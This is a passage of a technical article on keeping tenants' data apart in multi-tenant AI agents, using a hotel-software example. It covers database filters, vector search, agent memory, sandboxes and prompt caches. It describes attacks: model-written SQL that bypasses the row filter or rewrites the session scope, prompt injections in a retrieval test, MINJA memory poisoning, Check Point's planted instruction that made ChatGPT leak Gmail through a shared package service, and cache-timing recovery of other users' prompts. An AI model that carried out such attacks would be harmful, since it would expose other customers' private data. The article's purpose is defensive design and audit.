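The first uses the database engine. For each table with tenant data, the vendor creates a view, a stored query that behaves like a table. The view returns only the rows in the session's scope. The application's account may read the views but not the underlying tables. A tool that queries a table directly gets error 1142 and no rows.

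The second substitute leaves the database unchanged and sends every query through one application module. The module rejects SQL written as plain text and accepts only query objects from a builder, which cannot start without an entitlement and always adds the tenant filter. For a user with no hotels, the builder adds the condition 1 = 0, which is never true. It also puts brackets around any condition a tool supplies, so a fragment such as "1=1 OR hotel_id = 2" cannot widen the result. The researchers tried four such fragments, and every returned row belonged to the entitled tenant.

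| | Database views | Application module |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer forgets the filter | The view applies it anyway | The program stops with an error |
| Code goes round the control | Error 1142 and no rows | Every tenant's rows |
| Work needed in the database | A view for each table, helper functions and restricted accounts | None |

Both designs deal with a forgotten filter. They differ when code reaches the database another way, such as through a maintenance script that opens its own connection. With the module, the account can read everything, so the script can too. Baig and colleagues checked the program's structure and found that every registered tool that reads the database goes through the builder. That result applies to the version they examined, so someone has to repeat the check whenever the code changes.

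The production system ran the weaker design. Creating the views would have required company approval to alter the main production database. The researchers saw error 1142 only on a local copy of the database structure. However, their software refuses to start until the operator chooses one of the two designs, so nobody gets the weaker one by default.

The views are also weaker than real row-level security because they read the scope from a MySQL session variable, which the application's account can change at any time. Microsoft's SQL Server lets software make the equivalent value read-only for the rest of the connection. A vendor's choice of database, which may predate its agents, therefore affects how well it can confine them.

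Neither design can return a row that has no tenant number. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had none. Leaving them out is safe, but an assistant that adds up such a table will give Ana a total that is far too low, with no sign that rows are missing.

### Joined tables need their own filter

A filter on one table does not cover another table that the query joins to it. This query lists hotel A's bookings with the guests' phone numbers:

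```sql
SELECT r.arrival_date, g.name, g.phone
FROM reservations r
LEFT JOIN guests g ON g.id = r.guest_id
WHERE r.hotel_id = 1;
```

Every booking belongs to hotel A, but the guest records might not, because hotels share a guest registry in the system that Baig and colleagues studied. If a guest first stayed at hotel B and then books at hotel A, the new booking can point to the record that B created. Ana then sees the contact details that B's staff entered.

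The researchers examined all the links between tables in the database and found that about two fifths crossed from one tenant to another at least once. The worst link crossed in 15.72% of rows, while another from the same table crossed in only 0.0014%. A developer who checked only the second link would have concluded that the danger was negligible. Every crossing record the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number. They counted the crossings without running an unfiltered join on production data, so the figures show what such a join would expose.

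With row-level security, the vendor needs a policy on the guest table as well, because each policy belongs to a single table. Baig and colleagues' builder instead adds a condition to the join:

```sql
LEFT JOIN guests g ON g.id = r.guest_id
                  AND g.hotel_id = r.hotel_id
```

For a user with several hotels, the added condition is stricter than a policy. If Ben may read records from hotels A and B, a policy would allow a booking at A to bring in a guest record from B. The added condition prevents this kind of mix-up.

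With the stricter join, the front desk now sees no name or number on a booking that points to another hotel's guest record. The vendor can solve this by keeping a separate guest record for each hotel, but that requires changing the data, which a filter cannot do.

### What the filters cost

The policy for Ana compares one column with one number. If Ben is comparing hotels A and B, the database has to test each row against a set. The engine-based design stores this set as a list on the connection, because the application could omit a filter that it had to write into each query. Baig and colleagues found that the wording of this test made a very large difference.

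JSON_CONTAINS checks whether each row's tenant number is in the list of tenants in scope. Because the column is inside a function, the database can't use its index to jump to the right tenants and reads the whole index instead. JSON_TABLE turns the list into a small temporary table, and the database looks up each entry in the index. On the largest indexed table, with three tenants in scope, JSON_TABLE was 57 times faster (a median of 101 ms against 5,781 ms) and returned identical results.

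A query with the three numbers written directly into it took 81 ms. The researchers had earlier found JSON_TABLE to be faster, but they had timed each method in its own block on a server that was also handling live traffic. When they alternated the methods, the query with the numbers written in was faster.

The faster method needs an index on the tenant column, and about a fifth of the tables the tools could read had none. One older table stored the tenant number as text, so comparing it with an ordinary number forced a conversion, and the database's estimate of the work rose to 1,525 times that of the best method.

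The module in production writes the numbers directly into each query, which avoids the 57-fold penalty, but it was still slow. In a separate measurement, its query took 452 ms, against 65 ms for one with only the tenant filter. Of the extra 387 ms, 346 came from a condition that hides deleted records. The index lists tenants but not deletions, so the database has to fetch each candidate row to check it. Only about 36 ms came from checking that the tenant still exists. An index on both columns should remove most of the delay, but the researchers could not create one because they had access only to a read-only copy. If they are right, about nine tenths of the extra time was due to the missing index rather than tenant isolation itself.

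They trace a sudden jump in query time to the same gap. The table gives median times for scopes of different sizes.

| Tenants in scope | Application module | Query form used by the views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 ms | 186 ms |
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |

Somewhere between 10 and 15 tenants, the database switches from the tenant index to the deletion index, so it does roughly the same large amount of work however many more tenants there are. An operator with 15 hotels would wait ten seconds for each such lookup. Lookups are also slow for users with one hotel, like Ana, because the database chooses another plan for them, which takes longer than the lookup for ten hotels.

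Baig and colleagues conclude that the engine-based design is both safer and faster. The second column supports this for their database, although the views were never in production, so the times are for the kind of query that views would run. Both columns come from one company's tables, and another vendor's jump could come at a different number of tenants or not at all. Other vendors can still copy the audit by checking their indexes against the queries that the filter produces.

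### Agents that write their own SQL

In all these examples a programmer wrote the query and the model only chose when to run it. Some agents write the SQL themselves, so users can ask questions the programmer didn't anticipate. An attacker who influences the model can then influence the query.

Mondal, in *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security*, describes how PAR Technology, whose software serves more than 300 restaurant businesses, built such an agent on AWS. When two users ask for last week's total sales, a franchise owner with two restaurants should get $84,000 and a brand manager with 200 should get $9.2 million. PAR first considered putting the user's business in the prompt and having the model filter for it, but decided this was too unreliable for customers' data and built three layers around the model.

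The first layer is request signing. Each request carries tenant, business and user IDs, and a cryptographic signature protects these IDs against changes, as it does the claims in Ana's token. The three IDs must also form a registered combination. A signature shows only that nobody altered the IDs after signing, so the signing program must take them from the user's login.

In the second layer, a language model checks whether the question matches a business measure the system supports. A request to see everything about all businesses matches none, so the user gets a list of supported measures. The check makes answers more accurate and stops some vague requests. It is a probabilistic control because it depends on a model's judgement, although Mondal calls all three layers deterministic.

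The third layer does the isolating. Before the system calls the model that writes SQL, ordinary code uses the verified IDs to write the row filters. The model receives only the names and types of the columns in the filtered results, and writes a query against those. The system then joins the two pieces into one statement. For Ben, it would look like this:

```sql
WITH my_reservations AS (        -- written by code
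  SELECT * FROM reservations
  WHERE hotel_id IN (1, 2, 3)
)
SELECT hotel_id, COUNT(*)        -- written by the model
FROM my_reservations
GROUP BY hotel_id;
```

If Ben asks for hotel D's bookings, the filter leaves no matching rows, and standard SQL returns an empty result rather than the access denial Mondal describes. The assistant might then tell Ben that hotel D had no bookings, so the software should check for this case and report that he has no access.

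The protection depends on the model using the name my_reservations. If it writes FROM reservations instead, the filter above has no effect on that part of the query. Mondal argues that even a fully manipulated model can't refer to tables it has never seen, because an invented name causes an error. But a real name would work, and an attacker who knows it can type it into the question, or the model can guess an obvious one. Database permissions wouldn't block the query, because the account that runs it must be able to read the original tables for the filter to work. Mondal describes no check on the table names in the model's SQL and reports no attack tests. Without such a check, the design has the same weakness as the application module, since a query that avoids the filter can return every tenant's rows.

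A vendor can add the check in code. *Rovo + Forge SQL*, a post on Atlassian's developer forum, describes a validator that runs outside the model and accepts only SELECT statements on the intended table, without hidden joins or subqueries. The validator has to recognise all of the many ways to write a forbidden query in SQL.

Filtering the rows in the database is safer. In Google Cloud's *Secure and control access to application data*, the administrator creates a view that takes the user's ID as a parameter and returns only that user's rows. The administrator then gives the application's account access to the view and withdraws its access to the table, so the database rejects any query the model writes against the table directly.

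Row-level security also covers SQL written by a model, as long as the model cannot change the stored scope. In the policy for Ana, the application's own account stores the scope as a setting by calling set_config in a SELECT statement. A model with free use of the same connection could make the same call, replace hotel 1 with hotel 2, and read hotel B's rows in its next query. A rule that allows only SELECT statements would not prevent this. The vendor therefore has to block set_config in the model's SQL or keep the scope where the account cannot change it.

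## Separating documents, search indexes and agent memory

Row filters protect data that a program looks up by exact values, such as a date or a room number. Much of what a hotel assistant needs is prose instead, such as house rules, contracts and guests' emails, and the software usually finds the right passage by its meaning. It cuts each document into chunks of a few hundred words. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists, and an index stores the vectors. When Ana asks a question, the software turns it into a vector q in the same way and ranks each chunk d by a measure of closeness, commonly the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

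sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The closest few chunks then go into the context window.

Ownership plays no part in this formula. Suppose all 200 hotels' house rules share one index, and Ana asks what a late check-out costs. Hotel A's rule says €20 and hotel B's says €35, in almost the same words, so B's chunk may well rank first. Ana then sees another hotel's terms and may charge her guest the wrong fee, although nobody has attacked anything. *Securing the Agent* calls this the relevance-authorization gap and states what a safe search should return for user u:

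{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here D is the whole collection, θ is the lowest acceptable relevance and P is the access policy. Raising θ cannot replace the access check, because hotel B's late check-out rule is relevant to Ana's question.

### Three layouts for the index

A vendor can give each hotel its own index, divide one index into a partition for each hotel, or put every chunk in one shared index, tag it with its owner and filter by that tag. The vector databases Pinecone and Weaviate call their partitions namespaces and tenants, respectively.

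| Layout | Result if the code leaves out the hotel | Effect of other hotels' documents on the ranking | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index per hotel | An error, since the search has no target | None | 200 indexes to create, update and back up |
| One partition per hotel | An error, no results or a default partition, depending on the product | Usually none | One service, with limits on the number of partitions |
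| Shared index with a filter | Chunks from every hotel | Possible | Lowest |

The change in ranking comes from keyword searches that weight words by their rarity across all hotels. Cosine scores do not cause it, because each depends only on the question and a single chunk.

Every layout still depends on selecting the right hotel. As with database tools, the server should take the hotel's identity from the verified token, not from the model.

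### Filtering before the search or after it

With a shared index, the position of the filter matters a great deal. These two queries use pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, where <=> computes the distance between two vectors:

```sql
-- filter after the search
SELECT * FROM (
  SELECT hotel_id, passage FROM chunks
  ORDER BY embedding <=> :question LIMIT 10
) AS nearest
WHERE hotel_id = 1;

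-- filter before the search
SELECT hotel_id, passage FROM chunks
WHERE hotel_id = 1
ORDER BY embedding <=> :question LIMIT 10;
```

Suppose hotel A owns 1% of the chunks and the hotels' documents are so alike that A's are evenly mixed among the rest. The chance that the ten nearest chunks include any of A's is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, so filtering after the search leaves Ana with an empty result about nine times out of ten, even if hotel A has the passage she needs. The software would have to fetch about 1,000 chunks to expect ten of A's. Real documents are less evenly mixed, and a question that mentions hotel A's rooftop bar will mostly find A's chunks. Results for questions about check-out times and parking will be closer to evenly mixed.

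*Securing the Agent* measured this loss with a database that could filter only after the search. The software fetched five times as many chunks as it needed, then discarded those belonging to other tenants. Recall@5, the share of relevant chunks that appear in the first five results, fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks in the index to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. The filter took at most 3 ms, so a vendor monitoring only response times would not notice the loss.

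Late filtering can also expose data because other hotels' text has already left the database when the filter runs, and any code in between can log it or send it to a second model for re-ranking. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites Namboothiri's argument that, for this reason, authorization must come before any learned component. *Securing the Agent* treats late filtering as equally safe, which is right only if the filter runs on the server and nothing else handles the results first.

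Even with a perfect late filter, Ana could learn about other hotels. She could upload a document on some topic and then search for that topic. If her document does not come back, at least ten chunks from other hotels are closer to her question.

Filtering first can miss relevant chunks in a large collection. Comparing a question with every chunk is slow, so vector databases use approximate indexes, many of which follow links between similar chunks and examine only a small share. When nearly all the chunks on the way belong to other hotels, the search can stop before it has found ten of A's. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* cites Chronis and colleagues (2025) as finding that such filters break the assumptions behind these indexes' recall. Some products also apply the condition after the index scan even when the query is written the second way, so Ana's data stays separate but she misses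 answers. A vendor should therefore measure recall for its smallest hotel. If each hotel has only a few thousand chunks, the vendor can skip the approximate index and compare the question with all of that hotel's chunks.

### What the gated search experiment measured

*Securing the Agent* proposes combining four measures. The software tags each incoming document with its tenant, and every chunk inherits the tag. At search time, the server first checks whether the user may open the collection, then filters the chunks. All tenants share the model. The server, not the user's device, runs the loop in which the model requests tools and receives results.

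The researchers built this into OGX, an open-source framework, and tested it with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) that had 100 documents each. They sent 300 questions that sought another tenant's documents and 90 prompt injections, such as a claim to be an administrator. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of the questions retrieved at least one forbidden chunk, and 72 of the injections retrieved another tenant's text when the client ran the loop, compared with 56 when the server did. With the filter, none of the questions or injections did.

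The high leak rates are roughly what an unfiltered search should produce when the documents are in the index. The zeros are also unsurprising, since the filter compares tags and the wording of a question cannot change those tags. The experiment is useful because it shows that running the loop on the server didn't prevent leaks by itself. Running it there does stop a tampered client from skipping the filter by calling an unfiltered search.

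The paper also credits the filter with better results. In a test with artificial vectors, the share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 0.200 to 0.433. But a private index for each tenant, which held no other tenant's text, also scored 0.200, so the gain probably comes from returning shorter lists rather than from isolation. The position of the first relevant chunk is better evidence that isolation helps, because both the filter and the private index always put it first and the unfiltered search did not.

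The login check, policy check and lookup added about 19 ms to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer. Running the loop on the server added about three seconds, partly because the test waited for complete replies.

The guarantee depends on correct tags. If Ben uploads a contract for hotel B while his session is on hotel A, the software will tag it as A's, and the filter will give it to A's staff every time. The paper assumes correct tokens, tags that nobody changes, and a database that applies filters correctly. It does not cover leaks through timing or caches on a shared machine.

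### Memory that outlives the conversation

An agent with long-term memory writes some documents itself, in addition to those people supply. After a conversation, the software, often with a language model's help, extracts notes such as "Mr Haddad wants a room away from the lift" and stores them, usually as vectors. In a later conversation, it searches the notes and adds the closest matches to the context window. A note written while the agent served hotel B can therefore be retrieved when it serves Ana.

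*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) shows how easily an agent can retrieve one customer's records while serving another when customers share a memory. The researchers ran 115 simulated retail tasks for 53 customers, with notes from 910 earlier sessions. In 86 of the tasks, the five closest notes included another customer's record. The agent did its job about as well as it did without memory and accessed other customers' accounts no more often. The paper calls this result a boundary of the problem, not evidence of safety. The other customer's record was still in the context window, where it could influence a reply. Fairoze and colleagues showed that an observer can sometimes infer from ordinary answers which notes a model has received.

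According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each note to one user's account. Mem0, a memory service for developers, keeps all notes in the same physical storage and separates them by filtering on identifiers for the user, agent, session and application. Filtering by account is enough for Ana as long as she works at one hotel. Ben uses one account for three hotels, so a memory tied only to his account can bring details about hotel B's guests into his work for hotel A. The key for his notes must include the hotel as well as his name.

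*MemLeak* (Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces disclosure between users to pooled retrieval, meaning one search over everyone's notes. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, report that in its experiments with synthetic users, an ownership check blocked the leak at any of three points:

- in storage, by giving each user a separate partition;
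- in the query, by filtering on the owner recorded with each note;
- in the result, by checking the owner of every note before it reaches the model.

Partitions, query filters and checks on results can each work alone, but they are not interchangeable. A partition limits the damage when a programmer forgets a condition, while a query filter has to be present on every path. A check on results catches mistakes in the other two, but on its own it loses answers, as described above. Since a bug in one is unlikely to disable the others, a vendor has good reason to combine a partition with a final check.

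Programmers do forget the condition. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that the product AgentMemory failed its user isolation test. A later issue report identified a search path, shared by several functions, that omitted a scope filter. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark in which several people share one agent's memory, found that retrieval-based and external memory systems still disclosed unauthorized or deleted information.

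### Notes that lose their owner

A note can also lose its owner after the software has stored it correctly. Memory systems rewrite their contents, for example by condensing a long conversation into short facts, and each rewrite creates a new record that needs an owner. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes such a bug in its own memory system. Alice writes that she is meeting Mallory at three o'clock, and a language model condenses the note into a fact. The code that saves the fact doesn't copy Alice's identifier, so the owner field is empty, and the system treats the memory as belonging to the system as a whole.

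The researchers caught this before it exposed any outside user, and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the original note. It was the third bug of this type in the audit. A safer default would make a note without an owner readable by nobody, so that a forgotten line would cause a missing answer.

The service should look for duplicate notes only within the same hotel. Rejecting a new note because it nearly matches another hotel's note reveals that the other hotel has a similar one, just as a uniqueness rule on guests' email addresses reveals that an address is already in use.

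### A live memory service

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested access rules on MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them build and run. Each customer's agents belong to teams, and each note has a scope, such as one agent, one team or the whole customer. They count a search as correct if every note it returns has a scope that includes the agent that asked. This is scope confinement applied to notes instead of rows.

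In one experiment, four teams of six agents shared one customer's account. One agent in each team wrote a note for itself and a note for its team, each with a unique marker. All 24 agents then tried to find all eight notes, making 192 attempts, of which the rules allowed 28 and forbade 164. Search returned the note in 72 of the 164 forbidden attempts (44%) and missed it in 4 of the 28 allowed ones. In a separate test, agents searched 80 times for another team's notes and found none. The paper does not reconcile the two results.

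The service also let agents fetch a note by its identifier. The software had the calling agent's identity, but on this route it checked only that the note belonged to the right customer, so an agent without permission to read other teams' notes could still fetch one. The company corrected the fault the next day, and in a repeat test all 36 forbidden fetches failed. For such requests, the service now reports that the note does not exist, so it does not confirm that an identifier is real.

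All of this happened inside one customer's account. Margalit and colleagues say that the service enforces the boundary between customers on every route, but they did not test that boundary. The results matter most for a vendor that sets up Ben's three hotels as teams within one account, because the fault would have let agents at hotel A read hotel B's notes.

Margalit and colleagues' method is easy to copy. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) recommends a similar audit, in which two identities known to be separate try to reach each other's data through any path, including paths that should not exist. A hotel vendor could create two test hotels, plant a unique phrase in each, and look for it from the other hotel's account through search, direct fetches, summaries and duplicate warnings. Finding a phrase this way proves a leak, but a test that finds none covers only the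 paths tried.

### A lesson from hotel A that would help hotel B

Keeping all notes apart has a drawback, because some of what the agent learns at one hotel would help at another. For example, if a booking site rejects room rates with a comma in them, the agent has to discover this separately for each of the 200 hotels.

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, split the decision into two questions about each lesson e. G(e) is the set of people and agents for whom the lesson is valid, and D(e) is the set who could receive it without learning something private about its source. Those who may read it, Aud(e), must satisfy

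Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e).

The lesson about commas is valid everywhere and reveals nothing confidential, so every hotel may have it. Now suppose the assistant notices that hotel A's corporate clients accept a 12% price rise if breakfast is free. This lesson would be useful to every hotel in town, so G(e) is wide. That is also why A wouldn't want to share it, so D(e) contains only hotel A and the lesson has to stay there.

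Wang and colleagues' system, MIXUA, divides the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part and gives them to two separate writers. A note from the protected part can go only into its owner's memory. A note's label depends on which part it came from, not on the writer's judgement, so a writer cannot publish a protected note by mislabelling it. But if the division puts a private detail in the reusable part, the writer of shared notes receives it.

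The researchers tested the system on programming, spreadsheet and similar tasks with synthetic users and seven combinations of model and harness. They planted personal facts in files that the agents might open, such as a half-filled loan application.

| Memory | Tasks passed in the third round | Gain on tasks that only other users with other agents had tried | Cost per task, relative to no memory |
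|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | | 1 |
| Private to each user and agent | 77.6% | +1.6 points | 2 |
| One store shared by all | 85.5% | +8.9 points | 6 |
| MIXUA with periodic review | 89.8% | +13.9 points | 11 |

Sharing memory clearly helped, and keeping it private lost most of the benefit. At most 0.02% of the privacy checks found a planted fact where other users could read it, but 3.6% of checks under MIXUA with review found one user's document preferences in another user's memory. The division therefore reduces the risk of leaks but does not rule them out. It may also work less well for business secrets than for personal details, because a loan application looks private, whereas hotel A's discovery about breakfast looks like general advice.

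Sharing preferences between users can cause problems even when privacy is not at risk. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that other users' preferences interfered with an agent's work even when the preferences were labelled by source and the agent was told who the current user was and not to use anyone else's preferences. The paper's remedy is to search for preferences only in the current user's store, while still sharing experience of how to do tasks.

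A shared lesson can also carry an attack. Lin and colleagues describe MINJA, in which a user who can only ask an agent questions gets it to store malicious records. If hotels share a memory, a comment planted in a booking at hotel A could become a "lesson" that the assistant follows at hotel B, acting with hotel B's authority.

Strict non-interference forbids sharing even the lesson about commas, because hotel A's experience would then affect what hotel B's staff see. A vendor that wants to share such lessons has to let information flow between hotels, but it can limit the flow to one path. For example, agents could write only to their own hotel's memory, and a member of the vendor's staff could rewrite the technical lessons for a shared store that agents can read but not change. This is slower than MIXUA, and the staff member may make mistakes, but a guest's comment cannot reach another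 hotel without somebody reading it.

### What a summary can still reveal

Removing names alone doesn't make a note safe to share, because an average can reveal an individual value to anyone who knows the rest. Suppose two hotels in a town use the service and the assistant reports an average rate of €120. A hotel that charges €100 can work out that the other charges 2 × 120 − 100 = €140. A larger group gives less protection when its membership changes. If ten hotels average €110, the average becomes €112 after another joins, and the other rates haven't changed, the new hotel charges 11 × 112 − 10 × 110 = €132.

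Notes can also reveal more together than separately. One shared lesson might record that a hotel by the racecourse has its largest corporate group in March, and another that a certain bank's trainees, who travel in March, want early breakfasts. Anyone who reads both can guess where the bank's staff stay. In the MemJoin experiments, Yang and colleagues found that what memories reveal together depends more on how they connect than on which details each contains. A reviewer who approves lessons one at a time can miss these connections.

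Lin and colleagues therefore treat a summary as a new release that needs its own check, covering every note that contributed to it. A search can correctly return a summary that the user isn't permitted to read. However, *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that storing summaries substantially reduced how much private text an attacker could extract, with only a small loss of personalisation. It also found that deleting the original text was not enough, because information remained in the records derived from it.

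When hotel A leaves the service and asks the vendor to delete its data, the vendor has to find every note, summary and shared lesson that came from A. This is possible only if each record lists its sources, as MemClaw's records did. Margalit and colleagues built 50 chains of four notes, each derived from the one before, and traced every chain back to its start with the right author at each step.

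Deleting the derived records can make an agent much worse at answering questions. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that makes a note unreadable when any of its sources is deleted. On ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns made 73.0% of the derived notes unreadable when the notes summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when they summarised four turns at a time. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with the whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the four-turn ones. Similarly, the vendor would have to withdraw or rebuild a lesson distilled from all 200 hotels whenever any one of them left.

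## Separating the machines and services that tenants share

Filters and separate indexes protect stored data. But to answer Ana, the vendor's software also copies some of that data into running programs, including the agent's loop, a tool server, sometimes a program that executes code, and the server that runs the model. Other hotels may be using the same programs at the same time, so hotel B's data could also reach Ana through any of them.

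### Dedicated, pooled and mixed deployment

AWS's *Agent deployment models* describes three arrangements. In a siloed deployment, each tenant has its own agents, which share no computers, resources or execution environments with other tenants' agents. In a pooled deployment, all tenants use the same agents on the same infrastructure. A hybrid deployment combines the two, for example by giving each tenant a private copy of one agent and shared use of two others. A provider can also give a complete private stack to a few customers with strict compliance or performance needs and pool the rest. Routing software then sends each request to the right agents, which may have no information about which arrangement they are in.

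A hotel vendor might apply the three arrangements like this:

| Component | Dedicated | Mixed | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and tool server | One per hotel | One per hotel | One for all hotels |
| Sandbox where generated code runs | Separate machines | New virtual machine per session | New virtual machine per session |
| Helper services, such as package stores and queues | One per hotel | Shared | Shared |
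| Model server and its cache | One per hotel, at great expense | Shared | Shared |

The label "dedicated" is most often wrong for the bottom row. A vendor that buys model replies from an outside company shares that company's servers with all of the company's other customers, no matter how many private agents the vendor runs.

ZenML's *Multi-Tenant AI Agent Deployment with Secure Isolation Using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a siloed design at Axonius, a security company with hundreds of isolated customer environments. Each customer gets its own agent, and each session gets its own small virtual machine. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants*, a repost from AWS, describes a pooled design in which customers on the same price tier share an agent, but each session still gets its own small virtual machine. Sessions are therefore equally separate in both designs.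 The silo adds protection against mistakes in the agent's code, because a missing check in hotel A's copy can expose only what that copy can access.

That protection depends on the router sending each request to the right stack. If it sends Ana's request to hotel B's stack, everything there will treat her as one of B's staff unless the stack rejects tokens that don't name hotel B.

Pooling also creates the "noisy neighbour" problem, where one tenant's heavy use slows the service for the others. AWS recommends limiting usage at the agent's entry point and again at the shared components, such as the language model and the tools.

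### Asana's tool server

Asana, which sells project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let customers query their Asana data from AI applications. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could expose one organisation's data to users at another. UpGuard (2025), a security company that reviewed the disclosure, thinks the bug was in the first release, which would mean 34 days of exposure.

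The exposure did not involve anyone tricking a model. Asana told customers that it was "not a result of a hack", and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another organisation's data. The exposure covered only the kinds of object the user had permission to see, such as projects and tasks. In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), editor Lee Neely attributes it to access control that was not fully enforced. Code that checked whether a user could read tasks, but not whose tasks they were, would produce this result, though Asana has not confirmed that explanation.

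Asana took the server offline and described this as maintenance on its status page on 5 June, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). On 16 June it reported a bug there and notified every customer with a user who had tried the server. Service resumed on 17 June, after Asana had reset all connections so that each customer had to reconnect manually. Asana said roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

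The public incident report gave no details of the coding error, as Lyons noted in The Register, and Asana promised a full account only on request. Outsiders therefore don't know which check was missing. Customers had to search their own logs for other organisations' data.

MCP's authorization rules alone could not have prevented this, because they establish who is calling and leave the server to decide which rows to return. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, point out that each MCP server controls its own tools and their scope, so a weakness in one server can spread to every agent that depends on it. AWS's guidance offers a second barrier for pooled tool servers, where the server reads data with a credential limited to the caller's tenant. If the server's code fails to check the organisation, the storage service still refuses requests for another tenant's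 data.

### Running code that nobody has reviewed

Suppose Ana uploads a spreadsheet of room rates and asks for a chart. The model writes a short new program for each such request, and the vendor's software runs it without anyone reviewing it. A comment that a stranger left in a booking can influence what the program does. In ordinary hosted software, the vendor's programmers write the code and the tenants supply only data.

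The vendor should therefore assume that the program will do anything its surroundings permit. It might read files left by hotel B's session, find a password in the machine's settings, or send requests to other computers on the vendor's internal network. A database filter doesn't protect hotel B's guest list if the program finds a copy in a temporary file.

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network on a machine, and limits how much memory and processor time it can use. But all the containers on one machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system, and a bug in the kernel can let a program escape its container. In June 2025 SANS NewsBites reported that a US government agency had added a Linux kernel flaw to its list of flaws that attackers exploit. The flaw is in OverlayFS, which many containers use for their files, and it lets a local user gain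 higher privileges. Developers had released a fix in January 2023, and exploit code had been public since May 2023. The report was about Linux machines in general, but a vendor that separates tenants with containers also depends on prompt patching.

Each virtual machine has its own kernel. A program that compromises that kernel controls only its own virtual machine. To reach another, it must also compromise the hypervisor, the smaller piece of software that keeps virtual machines apart. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that leave out most of the simulated hardware, so a service can start one for every session. According to AWS's *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), this isolates tenants without the overhead of full virtual machines.

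| | Own files and processes | Own kernel | Own processor | Own helper services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Yes | No | No | Only if the vendor provides them |
| MicroVM | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the vendor provides them |
| Separate computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the vendor provides them |

Sharing a processor also carries a small risk. In *I Know What You Asked* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which one virtual machine recovered another's private key by monitoring the processor's cache. For most hotel vendors, the risk in the last column is greater.

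### Isolated containers with a shared package service

ChatGPT runs generated code in containers, and containers belonging to different accounts cannot contact each other. The containers sometimes need to install software. OpenAI did not want to give them direct internet access, so it routed their requests through an internal package service, which every container could reach.

The security company Check Point found that this service let separate containers attach metadata notes, called properties, to stored items and read one another's notes. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a note written from one account's container could be read from another account's container moments later.

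Check Point combined this channel with an instruction planted in the victim's session. While answering an ordinary question, ChatGPT then read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only visible sign was a label beside the reply, which the system recorded after reading the email.

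eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the channel had closed by the time Check Point finished its report, and that OpenAI confirmed it had retired the service. Check Point also says that the same service played a part in the later compromise of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that it had demonstrated the weakness before then.

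Replacing the containers with microVMs would not have closed this channel, because it ran through a service that each sandbox was allowed to use. One account's commands changed what another account could read, so the system fails Goguen and Meseguer's test for non-interference. The remedy is to let sandboxes fetch packages but not write anything back, or to give each tenant a separate service.

The hotel vendor should list every service that two hotels' sandboxes can both reach, including queues, log stores and temporary storage, and check whether one hotel's sandbox can read what another's writes there. It can do this by planting a unique phrase, as in the test for agent memory.

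### How a prompt cache reveals other people's text

As a language model processes a prompt, the server computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it needs for the tokens that follow. It keeps them in memory as the KV cache. A token's key and value depend only on that token and those before it, so two prompts with the same first 4,000 tokens have the same entries for those tokens. Wu and colleagues put the size at roughly 1 MB per token, or about 4 GB for 4,000 tokens. Popular serving programs therefore keep the entries and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which is called prompt caching.

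The saving is large for a hotel vendor, because every hotel's prompt may open with the same instructions and tool descriptions. Model companies pass some of it on to their customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports a 90% discount on cached input tokens for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.0.

A cached prompt also gets a faster reply. Let T(x) be the time until the first token of the reply to prompt x. For two prompts of similar length,

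E[T(x) | x begins like a cached prompt] < E[T(x) | x does not].

If several customers share the cache, anyone who sends a guess at another customer's prompt and gets an unusually quick reply learns that somebody else has recently sent text with the same beginning. The guess has to match from the first token, because reuse always starts there.

Wu and colleagues showed that such a signal can be used to recover a whole prompt. They tested SGLang, an open-source serving program that moves requests to the front of the queue when they share a long opening with cached text. They could therefore tell which guess had matched from the order of the replies, without relying on raw response time. By repeating this, they rebuilt other users' prompts one token at a time.

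| What the attacker knew beforehand | Prompts recovered in full or in part | Average share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The template the application uses | 99% | 99% |
| The user's input, but not the template | 98% | 91% |
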